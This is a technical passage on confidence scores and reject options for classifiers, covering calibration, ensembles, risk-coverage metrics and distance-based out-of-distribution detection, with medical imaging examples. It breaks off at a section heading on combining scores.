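Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number $T$ before the softmax. The user chooses the $T$ that makes the true labels in the calibration set most probable. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, setting $T = 2$ lowers the top probability from 0.936 to 0.736. The predicted class never changes. A user who has all the class probabilities but not the logits can use the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because they differ from the logits only by a shared constant that the softmax cancels.

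Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles produce several predictions for the same input. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, running the network several times on each input and averaging the softmax values. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) used 10 runs and saw no notable improvement from more, while Jaeger and colleagues used 50. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Bernhardt and colleagues combined three networks, and Rabanser and Papernot (2025) combined five in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

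| Method | Access needed | Extra training | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | All class probabilities | None, apart from fitting one number | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | The network itself, with dropout layers | None | 10 to 50 |
| Ensemble | Several networks, or the data and computing to train them | One full training run per network | 3 to 5 |

A user who reaches the network only through a vendor's web service can apply temperature scaling but usually cannot turn on dropout. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a method that combines checkpoints saved during a single training run, which takes less computation than an ensemble. It works only if the developer kept the checkpoints and shares them.

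An ensemble's confidence score depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking the top probability. Pugnana and colleagues write one ensemble score as the average of the networks' top probabilities. If one network calls a lesion benign at 90% and another calls it malignant at 90%, this score is 90% despite the contradiction. Averaging the probabilities for each class first gives a top probability of 50%, which is a much better warning of the disagreement.

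### Comparing two scores on ten predictions

Suppose a network classifies ten photographs and gets two wrong. When the predictions are ranked from most to least confident, the errors come third and tenth under score A, and sixth and seventh under score B. The table shows the selective error as the system accepts more predictions.

| Accepted | Score A | Score B | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
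| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 0% |
| 9 | 11.1% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Plotting such a column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, the AURC, is the average of the ten values, following the definition for a finite dataset in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), and lower is better. The excess area, or e-AURC, is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, which places every correct prediction above every error. The AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, replaces the selective error with the number of accepted errors divided by all ten cases. Rabanser and Papernot say it is meant to reduce the weight of low coverage levels. The AUROC is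 the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen error. Under both A and B, the correct prediction scores higher in 10 of the 16 possible pairs.

| Metric | Score A | Score B | Perfect ranking | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.153 | 0.112 | 0.031 | 0.200 |
| e-AURC | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0 | 0.169 |
| AUGRC | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.110 |
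| AUROC | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 |

B has the better AURC, but the scores tie on AUGRC and AUROC. For a fixed set of predictions without ties, the AUGRC and the AUROC put scores in the same order, because both depend only on the sum of the errors' ranks. The AURC gives much more weight to errors among the most confident predictions. With ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC, compared with 0.010 for an error in last place. This weighting suits a user who will accept only the most confident predictions, but a single wrong label near the top can determine which score looks better.

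None of these numbers is enough to choose a score. With an error limit of 5%, a user can accept two of the ten predictions using A and five using B. With a limit of 15%, the user can accept nine using A but still only five using B. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports this problem with Monte Carlo dropout, where a method can have a good area and still do worse at the coverage where it will be used. A user who already has an error limit should compare the coverage each score allows at that limit. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for a range of limits and checks on held-out data that the error stays within each one.

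The AURC also depends on the network's accuracy. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid it for this reason, since an ensemble usually classifies better than a single network and may get a lower curve without ranking its predictions any better. Jaeger and colleagues prefer it because it takes accuracy into account, whereas a method that changes the network can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect. ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates the probability the classifier gives to the true class, beat Monte Carlo dropout on AUROC for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC, 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet. Accuracy should count when someone is choosing between complete systems, because they care about the errors that get through. Someone choosing a score for one fixed network can use either metric,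 because accuracy is the same for every candidate.

The e-AURC only partly corrects for accuracy. A random ranking has an average e-AURC of 0.169 when two of ten predictions are wrong and 0.090 when one is, so a more accurate network gets a better (lower) e-AURC even if its ranking is no more useful.

All of these metrics give every error the same weight. Score A in the example would have the same AURC whether the error in third place were a missed melanoma and the one in tenth place a false alarm, or the other way round. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves this for any metric that depends only on the risk-coverage curve, and shows that the system with the lower AURC can be worse when some errors are more harmful than others.

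Published AURC values are also hard to compare across papers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) averages over coverage levels from 1/n to 1 rather than from 0 to 1. It also warns that pooling the predictions of several separately calibrated networks can give an AURC quite different from the average of the networks' individual AURCs.

### Where the gap to a perfect ranking comes from

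At coverage $c$, a perfect ranking reaches the upper bound on accuracy that a pilot sample can reveal: $a/c$ for a network that is right on a share $a$ of all cases, or 100% where $c \le a$. Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between this ideal and the actual accuracy the selective classification gap. Its average over all coverage levels is the e-AURC. They bound it by five terms:

$$\text{gap}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{sampling}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$$

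Label noise covers errors that even the best possible classifier would make, such as those on lesions that look the same but have different diagnoses. Model limits cover errors that a better network would avoid. Ranking error is the accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong cases. Sampling noise comes from measuring on a finite test set and shrinks with the square root of the set's size. The last term covers distribution shift and imperfect training.

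Suppose a network classifies 50 easy photographs, each with a 98% chance of being right, and 50 hard ones, each with an 80% chance. Its accuracy is 89%, so a perfect ranking, which places every correct answer above every wrong one, would have no errors at 50% coverage. A score that accepts 40 easy and 10 hard photographs gets 94.4% right on average, 5.6 percentage points below the perfect ranking. Accepting only the 50 easy photographs would give 98%, so 3.6 points of that gap are ranking error. The other 2 points come from label noise and model limits, and no score can remove them from this network.

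The five terms are more useful as a checklist than as an exact breakdown. Together they give an upper bound, and Rabanser and Papernot note that they interact, since a stronger network often ranks predictions better too. Their formal definition of the model-limits term is also flawed. With two classes, the term is zero whenever the network predicts class 1, even if a better classifier would have predicted class 0. The bound holds if the term is redefined as the accuracy lost relative to the best possible classifier. For a user who cannot retrain the network, choosing a better confidence score reduces only the ranking error.

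### Why rescaling barely changes which cases are rejected

Rescaling confidence scores without changing their order does not change which cases the system accepts at a given coverage. Bernhardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two simulated models that make the same predictions. The first model's confidence score is its true chance of being right, $p$, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second model's score is $0.9 + 0.1p$. Their calibration errors, meaning the average difference between confidence and accuracy within groups of similar confidence, are 0.02 and 0.45, but both have an AUROC of 0.82.

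Rescaling matters once the user reads the threshold as a probability. If the user rejects every case with confidence below 95%, the first model accepts the 5% of cases with $p$ above 0.95, and its selective error is 2.5%. The second accepts every case with $p$ above 0.5, which is half of them, and its selective error is 25%. Chow's rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities, but the user can set a threshold without them by counting errors on a calibration set.

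Temperature scaling does little more than rescale confidence scores. However, when there are three or more classes, it can change which of two inputs has the higher score, although papers often state otherwise. This cannot happen with two classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. The top softmax probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at $T = 1$, but 0.411 and 0.428 at $T = 3$, so the second input now has the higher score. A high temperature makes the score depend more on how far all the other classes are behind the top class, and less on whether a single class is close to it.

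Rabanser and Papernot argue that such reversals are rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak because the order stays reversed past those temperatures. The better evidence that the effect is small comes from experiments. Rabanser and Papernot compared the plain softmax score on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling, an ensemble of five networks, and self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces training labels with the network's own predictions. Rabanser's thesis gives the numbers.

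| Network | Measure | Softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | e-AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | e-AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | e-AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
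| | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

In the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed the e-AURC. Ensembles reduced the e-AURC by 16% to 24%. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this reduction to the ensembles' better ranking, but ensembles also change the predictions, so some of it may come from higher accuracy, which improves the e-AURC even when the ranking does not improve. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 cut the e-AURC by more than half, far more than any change of confidence score did.

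They found a similar pattern with language models on multiple-choice exam questions. The e-AURC was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version. For the smaller model, the e-AURC was 0.018 on the quarter of questions they classed as easiest and 0.316 on the quarter they classed as noisiest. They attribute this difference to label noise, but they sorted the questions by agreement between people and language models, which probably sorted them by difficulty too.

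Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all scores in an interval with one value, so the system can no longer rank the cases within that interval. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by a different number and can reorder cases for the worse. Rabanser recommended refined versions of both methods in his thesis to improve the ranking. In a later paper, he and Papernot advise against binning and vector scaling, citing experiments in which they consistently lowered the AUROC. A user who needs both a good ranking and readable probabilities can rank by the original score and show the calibrated probability next to it.

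Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a better ranking was possible by training a small network on held-out cases to predict the classifier's errors from its embeddings. The network ranked cases only slightly better than the classifier's own confidence on CIFAR-10, but much better on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, which means that the embeddings for those two datasets contain information about errors that the softmax score misses. A small gain is weaker evidence than they suggest that no better ranking exists, because a different predictor or more labels might still have found one.

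### What the benchmarks found

Two large comparisons from 2022 found that more elaborate methods did not reliably beat the softmax baseline. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields, rarely tested against each other before, on six image collections and several kinds of changed data. On ordinary test images from CIFAR-100, a convolutional network's AURC was 0.070 with the maximum softmax probability, 0.077 with entropy and 0.088 with the maximum logit. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the AURC was 0.062 with the softmax score, 0.090 with the maximum logit and 0.143 with ConfidNet. Averaging over dropout runs lowered the softmax AURC there to 0.053, but with a Vision Transformer it raised the AURC from 0.086 to 0.113.

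The maximum logit did better than softmax on classes the network had never seen. On a mix of CIFAR-100 images and images from another collection, its AURC was 0.270, against 0.321 for softmax. A user who mainly expects unfamiliar inputs could reasonably prefer it, though it catches fewer ordinary mistakes.

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, from tissue slides to chest X-rays, keeping the network architecture and the use of dropout in training the same throughout. No score consistently outperformed softmax. Ensembles raised accuracy on every dataset, for example from 83.8% to 85.3% on one set of tissue slides, but did not consistently improve the AUROC for detecting errors. Tests with two further architectures gave the same result. The softmax baseline was the best available choice, but it did not detect errors well. Its AUROC was above 0.75 on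 every dataset, yet a threshold that kept 80% of the correct predictions still let through a high share of the errors on most datasets.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* that many popular methods for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs made errors harder to detect. Calibration methods often only lowered average confidence to match accuracy, and methods for unfamiliar inputs lowered the confidence of correct predictions. In both cases, the confidence scores of correct and wrong predictions moved closer together. Their remedy changes how the network is trained, so it doesn't help someone who receives an already trained network.

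Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly refined this picture. Rabanser and Papernot's ensembles improved on softmax for every network in the table, but on a measure that also rewards accuracy. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform scores from a single run, and cites a medical benchmark under distribution shift in which no score was consistently best. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) still treats the maximum softmax probability as the standard baseline for predicting errors.

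The simple scores differ so little that picking the best one takes many labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* compared the maximum softmax probability, entropy and margin for two networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each score was best in at least one of the four combinations of network and dataset. The paper's method needed between 68% and 91% of the labels to identify the best score with certainty on a fixed pool of 10,000 images. Estimating the best score takes fewer labels, but a user with a few hundred labelled cases will mostly be choosing by luck.

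The maximum softmax probability, computed in 64-bit precision, is a sensible default score. A user with several networks can average their softmax probabilities for each class and take the maximum of those averages. Another score should replace this default only if it gives clearly higher coverage at the error limit on a labelled pilot sample kept separate from the calibration set.

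## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Output scores compare the classes with one another, so a picture of a shoe can get a high softmax value for "benign". A distance score instead uses the network's embeddings to compare the input with reference examples, ideally the training set.

### Why distances between raw pixels or words mislead

In a photograph with 100 × 100 pixels and brightness values from 0 to 1, making every pixel 0.1 brighter moves the photograph a Euclidean distance of √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. Erasing a mole that covers 10 × 10 pixels and is 0.5 darker than the skin moves it only √(100 × 0.5²) = 5. The brighter photograph is therefore twice as far from the original as the one without the mole.

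Counting the words that differ between two sentences has the same weakness. "The lesion is benign" differs by one word from its negation, "The lesion is not benign", but by two from "The growth is harmless", which has a similar meaning.

Distances between a network's embeddings are usually more useful than distances between raw inputs. A network trained to classify moles, for example, has learned to respond to the mole more than to the lighting. Raw features can work if there are few of them and each is meaningful, such as age or blood pressure. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) got the clearest gains from their distance score on small tabular datasets of this kind.

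### From an embedding to a percentile

1. Choose a layer. The usual choice is the last one before the logits. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that it worked better than the smaller projection layer that some training methods add after it.
2. Run the network on the reference examples and store each embedding with its label. A user without the training data can use other labelled cases, and the distance then shows how far an input lies from those cases.
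3. Divide each embedding by its length, $z = h/\lVert h \rVert$, so that only its direction counts.
4. Do the same for the new input and compute its distance from the stored embeddings.
5. Compare this distance with those of held-out cases, which belong to neither the training set nor the reference set. If $b$ of $n$ held-out cases lie at least as far away as the new input, its percentile is $p = (b+1)/(n+1)$.

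If 12 of 1,000 held-out cases lie at least as far from the training data as the new input, $p$ is 13/1,001, or 1.3%. When the new input is exchangeable with the held-out cases, $p$ is 5% or lower at most 5% of the time. A system that rejects inputs with $p$ at or below 5% therefore sends up to about one in twenty familiar cases to review. The value of $p$ is neither the probability that the input is familiar nor the chance of an error.

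The comparison needs held-out cases because the embeddings of training examples tend to lie unusually close to one another. For this reason, *ShiftGuard* kept the images that defined its class centres separate from those used in later steps. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a shortcut that sorts the distances within the reference set and sets the cut-off at the $n(1-\alpha)$-th distance, where α is the accepted share of false alarms. If the reference set is also the training set, this cut-off can flag too many new cases.

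Some classes are more spread out than others, so a user may want a separate percentile for each. *Extensible Machine Learning for Encrypted Network Traffic Application Labeling via Uncertainty Quantification* (Jorgensen, Holodnak and colleagues, 2022) does this for a network that sorts encrypted internet traffic into five categories. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the held-out distances of each class and scored a new input by the area under the curve beyond its distance. When they tested the network on Zoom traffic, which belonged to none of the categories, it marked over 77% of the samples as significantly unfamiliar. After they retrained it on about two hours of labelled Zoom traffic, that share fell to 26%.

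Percentiles for rare classes are coarse. With 19 held-out cases, the lowest possible percentile is 1/20, or 5%. A smooth curve can give lower values, but those values depend on the assumed shape of the curve's tail.

### Formulas for five measures

The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a cloud of points around its mean. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of the reference embeddings in class $c$, and let Σ be their covariance around the class means, pooled over all $N$ examples:

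$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^T, \qquad d_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The score is the smallest $d_c(z)$ over all classes. The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the classes vary widely. This formula gives a squared distance. Some papers take the square root, which doesn't change the order of the inputs.

The covariance matrix has an inverse only if the reference examples outnumber the dimensions of the embedding, so 300 labelled cases are too few for a 2,048-dimensional embedding. Jorgensen and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, which works with fewer examples but ignores every direction in which the reference examples do not vary, so a novel input that differs from them only in such a direction will appear close to them.

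Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the distance $d_0(z)$ to a single cloud fitted to all classes together:

$$d_{\text{rel}}(z) = \min_c \left[d_c(z) - d_0(z)\right]$$

In a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 images as novel inputs, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated novel from familiar images. The many remaining directions added similar amounts to both distances, which obscured the difference. The subtraction nearly cancels these amounts, and it raised the AUROC, here the chance that a novel input gets a larger distance than a familiar one, from 75.0% to 81.1%. But with a Vision Transformer pre-trained on a large collection and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better, with an AUROC of 94.4%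 against 93.1%.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It is the distance to the $k$-th closest reference embedding, whatever its label:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The best $k$ grows with the size of the reference set. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has over a million training images.

The trust score of Jiang and colleagues takes the predicted class $\hat y$ into account. It divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class:

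$$\text{trust}(z) = \frac{\min_{c \neq \hat y} d(z, H_c)}{d(z, H_{\hat y})}$$

Here $H_c$ is the set of reference examples of class $c$ that remain after removing a chosen fraction that lie in sparse regions and may be outliers. The distance from the input to the closest example in that set is $d$. A value below 1 means that another class is closer to the input than the predicted one.

A user can also count the neighbours that share the predicted label:

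$$\text{agreement}(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{y_{(i)} = \hat y\}$$

*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) measures trust by aggregating information over an input's neighbourhood. Schmaltz's estimator instead counts neighbours that the network classified correctly.

### Three inputs on which the measures disagree

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions and the user skips normalisation. The eight benign reference examples form two groups, perhaps moles on light and on dark skin. One group lies at (−1, 5), (1, 5), (−1, 7) and (1, 7), and the other at (−1, −5), (1, −5), (−1, −7) and (1, −7). The four malignant examples lie at (3, 5), (5, 5), (3, 7) and (5, 7).

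The benign mean is (0, 0) and the malignant mean is (4, 6). The pooled variance is 1 horizontally and 25 vertically, so the Mahalanobis distance to a class mean is the squared horizontal deviation plus the squared vertical deviation divided by 25. The network classifies every input with a horizontal coordinate above 1.4 as malignant.

| Input | Prediction | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Distance to third neighbour | Trust score | Agreeing neighbours |
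|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | Benign | 0 | −0.4 | 5.1 | 1.14 | 3 of 3 |
| B (1.5, 6) | Malignant | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.62 | 1 of 3 |
| C (−9, 6) | Benign | 82.4 | 49.3 | 10.0 | 1.49 | 3 of 3 |

For comparison, the reference examples have Mahalanobis distances between 1.0 and 3.0, and their third neighbours are 2.0 to 2.8 away.

Input A lies at the benign mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is the lowest possible. But there are no examples near the mean, and A's third-nearest neighbour is almost twice as far away as any reference example's. Input B has close neighbours, but the closest are benign and the network classifies B as malignant, so its trust score and agreement are low. Input C is far from every example but has the best trust score of the three. It is 8 units from the nearest benign example and 12 from the nearest malignant one, and the score depends only on the ratio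 of these distances, not on their size.

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances measure how far an input lies from the training data, while the trust score and neighbour agreement measure how well the predicted label fits the nearby training examples. A user concerned about both unrelated images, such as shoes, and moles that are easily confused needs one measure of each kind.

### Novel inputs and wrong predictions

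Rejecting inputs with high novelty scores lowers the error rate only if the network does worse on novel inputs. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs come from the clinic's usual cameras, and the network gets 38 of them wrong. The other 50 come from a new camera, and it gets 5 wrong. Rejecting all 50 lowers the selective error only from 4.3% to 4.0% and discards 45 correct predictions. If the 50 were pictures of shoes and the network got them all wrong, rejecting them would lower the selective error from 8.8% to 4.0%.

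Most of the errors in this example are on familiar photographs, where distance is a weaker signal than softmax confidence. *ShiftGuard* measured the distance from each CIFAR-10 test image to the centre of its predicted class. When an error was compared with a correct prediction, the error had the larger distance 82.2% of the time and the lower maximum softmax probability 92.3% of the time. With 250 calibration images, no distance threshold could meet the 5% error limit, but an entropy threshold could. The study's distance measure ignored correlations between dimensions, and its test set included no novel inputs, on which distance could have helped.

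*A Canary in the Neural Mine* argues that most distance scores measure how well an embedding separates the classes. The softmax probability already reflects this, because the final layer computes it from the same embedding, but it misses variation in directions that barely affect the network's confidence.

Jiang and colleagues found that the trust score beat the classifier's own confidence on small tabular datasets, but its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image datasets it gave little or no improvement, and they describe their CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Their theory predicts when a classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier. If an early melanoma looks just like a mole, even the best classifier will call it benign, and a high trust score will not reveal the error.

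*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) appears to show a closer link between distance and error. It compared whole batches of inputs with the training data and used the distance of the misclassified batch as the initial alarm threshold. In a driving simulation, the misclassified cases lay farther from the training data than the correct ones. However, the classifier was right about 80% of the time, so the misclassified batch was much smaller, and small samples tend to differ more from any reference by chance. In a second test, on traffic signs, the network made so few errors that the researchers excluded one class of sign to produce more, so many of the errors were on novel inputs by design. The method also measures batches rather than individual inputs, so it can detect a changed camera but cannot pick out a single photograph to reject.

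Scholz, Hauer and colleagues object in *Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* that anomaly detection based only on the data flags the same inputs for every model, even if the models have different weak points. This objection applies fully to filters on raw inputs and less to distances between embeddings, which differ from one network to another. But those distances still include no information about where the network fails.

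Scholz and colleagues trained a second network to recognise inputs on which the first one had a high loss. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the error rate was 12.0% on all test images and 3.3% on the 63% that the combined system accepted. The second network needed 10,000 labelled images, far more than most users of a finished model can collect.

### Novel inputs with familiar embeddings

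Distance can also fail to detect novel inputs. A network learns features that separate its training classes, and nothing in training requires it to learn others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The embeddings of cats and dogs overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network has no dog class, so it misclassifies every dog, and the failure therefore also matters for a reject option.

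To see how much information the embeddings contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and novel embeddings, which a real user could not do. Even with a very large network pre-trained on images from across the internet, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points below perfect on the hardest comparison with ImageNet. A non-linear method might separate some embeddings that a linear one cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible. Still, the result suggests that larger networks will not soon remove the problem.

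Much of the remaining failure came from directions that did not help separate familiar from novel images. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated the two, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. Choosing those directions required examples of the novel images, and the directions that worked best for one kind of novel image made other kinds harder to detect. If a clinic tunes its distance score on pictures of shoes, the score may therefore get worse at detecting scans from a broken sensor.

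Distance methods most often miss novel inputs that resemble the training data. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that these methods easily detect inputs very unlike the training data but often give similar ones the same scores as familiar inputs. It attributes this partly to extreme embeddings in the training set, which distort the reference used to measure distance. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix used in the Mahalanobis distance. In its tests on novel images similar to the training data, this raised the method's average AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8%. A threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images still accepted 62.5% of the novel ones, down from 73.3%.

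The miss rate is the share of novel inputs that reach the classifier, although most papers call it the false-positive rate. Even after the correction, more than half of the novel images that resemble the training data would reach the classifier.

Li and colleagues also question whether flagging every change is desirable. Developers often train networks to ignore lighting or camera type so that they keep working when these change. If this training works, photographs from a new camera get correct predictions and embeddings close to those of the training data, so a low distance is appropriate. A low distance is a problem when a photograph shows a new disease, because the prediction is wrong but doesn't get flagged.

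### How the layer and normalisation change the result

Müller and Hein (2025) showed in *Mahalanobis++* that the performance of the Mahalanobis distance can vary widely between networks. A SwinV2 network had higher ImageNet accuracy (87.1%) than an older Vision Transformer (84.5%), but the distance missed 58.2% of novel images with SwinV2 and 31.3% of the same images with the older network.

The cause was variation in the length of the embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the embeddings of every class form a similar, bell-shaped cloud, which would give them similar lengths. In SwinV2 the lengths varied widely, both between and within classes, and short embeddings got small distances whether the input was familiar or not. Single-colour images activate the network weakly and have short embeddings, so this detector, though considered strong, often accepted plain black rectangles.

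Dividing each embedding by its length before computing the means and the covariance lowered SwinV2's miss rate from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also tested SwinV2 on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, counting a miss rate of 10% or higher as a failure. It failed on ten sets without normalisation and on none with it. Across 44 networks and five collections of novel images, normalisation lowered the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three networks did not improve, including the older Vision Transformer, whose embedding lengths were already regular and whose average miss rate rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

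Normalisation matters even more for nearest-neighbour distance. Sun and colleagues found that it lowered the miss rate by 61 percentage points on ImageNet. Without it, familiar images had longer embeddings, which put them far from one another and made them look novel. After normalisation, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours in the same order, so the software can use either.

The two studies differ on which distance works better. In 2022, Sun and colleagues reported an average miss rate of 54.7% for nearest-neighbour distance and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, using one ImageNet network and no normalisation for the Mahalanobis distance. In a later comparison of many more networks, Müller and Hein reported average miss rates of 34.9% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance, 48.9% for nearest-neighbour distance and 52.7% for the maximum softmax probability. Their broader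 comparison makes the normalised Mahalanobis distance the better default when there are enough reference examples to estimate the covariance. Nearest-neighbour distance is preferable when a class consists of separate groups, as with input A in the example above, because the class mean may lie where there are no examples.

The best layer for measuring distance depends on the kind of novelty. Layers near the output discard details that don't help separate the classes, while earlier layers keep more of the texture, lighting and noise. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues for combining Mahalanobis distances from several layers and warns against center loss, a training penalty that pulls each class's embeddings towards a single point. A user who can't change how the vendor trained the network can still compare two or three layers on held-out familiar cases and several kinds of novel ones.

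### What it costs to keep reference data

To use nearest-neighbour distance, the user must keep the reference embeddings for as long as the system runs. The embeddings of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images take up about 10.5 gigabytes, at 2,048 four-byte numbers per image. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the images worked about as well, with $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10. With this sample, the average miss rate was 54.3% instead of 54.7%, and the time per image fell from 10.3 to 7.0 milliseconds. A small random sample can still miss a rare group, so a clinic should sample separately from each type of lesion and each camera.

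The Mahalanobis distance requires storing only the class means and one covariance matrix, about 25 megabytes for the same network. Storing these instead of individual embeddings also reduces the privacy risk. An embedding of a patient's photograph can still contain information about that patient, so a clinic should protect it as it protects the photograph, and has to find and delete it if the patient withdraws consent. Means over thousands of patients reveal much less about any one of them, but the mean of a class with a single patient is that patient's embedding.

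### Domains of valid use in toxicology and environmental mapping

Modellers in toxicology have long had to state where their predictions are valid. They predict a chemical's toxicity from descriptors of its structure, such as its size or how readily it dissolves in fat. In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on principles for validating such models for regulation, including that each model should have a defined domain of applicability.

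One common way to define this domain uses a quantity called leverage. Let $X$ be the table of descriptors for the $n$ training chemicals, with an added column of ones, and let $x$ be the corresponding row for a new chemical. Its leverage is

$$\ell = x^T (X^T X)^{-1} x,$$

which is a rescaled Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all training chemicals. The usual cut-off is $3q/n$, where $q$ is the number of descriptors plus one. The average leverage of the training chemicals is exactly $q/n$, so the cut-off is three times the average. With 100 chemicals and four descriptors, it is 3 × 5/100 = 0.15.

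This cut-off is a convention that depends on the size of the table, not on prediction errors. A chemical can also have ordinary descriptor values but contain a reactive group that no training chemical had, the same failure as in the example of the dogs and cats. Many toxicologists therefore also check whether the training set covers the chemical's structural fragments.

Environmental scientists face a similar problem when they train a model on field samples from a few regions and use it to map a whole continent. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) proposed marking an "area of applicability" on such maps. They scale the predictors, such as rainfall and elevation, and weight each by its importance in the model. They then calculate a dissimilarity index for each location by dividing its distance to the nearest training sample by the average distance between training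 samples.

Meyer and Pebesma set the cut-off by cross-validation, which splits the training samples into groups and holds out one group at a time. They compute each sample's index relative to the nearest sample in a different group. The cut-off is the largest index that is not an outlier, where an outlier is more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. If the lower and upper quartiles are 0.10 and 0.20, the cut-off can be at most 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.10 = 0.35. Locations with an index above the cut-off fall outside the area of applicability.

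The same cross-validation measures the model's error. A user can expect roughly this error on average inside the area, although individual predictions may be far worse. It is not a reliable estimate for inputs outside the area. Both the cut-off and the error depend on how the modeller forms the cross-validation groups. Random groups leave almost every held-out sample with a close neighbour in the training data, which gives a narrow area and a low error, while holding out whole regions gives a wider area and a higher error.

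A clinic with labelled photographs from several hospitals, none of which supplied the network's training data, can use embeddings to set a distance cut-off. It leaves one hospital at a time out of the reference set and measures how far that hospital's photographs lie from the remaining ones. It uses these distances to set the cut-off, then records the network's errors on the left-out photographs within it. This gives the clinic an error rate for photographs that fall within the cut-off but come from a hospital new to the reference set.

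## Combining output confidence with distance

Softmax confidence detects ordinary mistakes well but often misses unfamiliar inputs, and distance to the training data tends to do the reverse. In a simulation in *Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (2025), which used a simple classifier trained on two overlapping classes, the maximum softmax probability detected only the classifier's mistakes and the Mahalanobis distance detected only the novel inputs. A reject option should catch both, so combining the two scores is natural.

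### When a second score adds information

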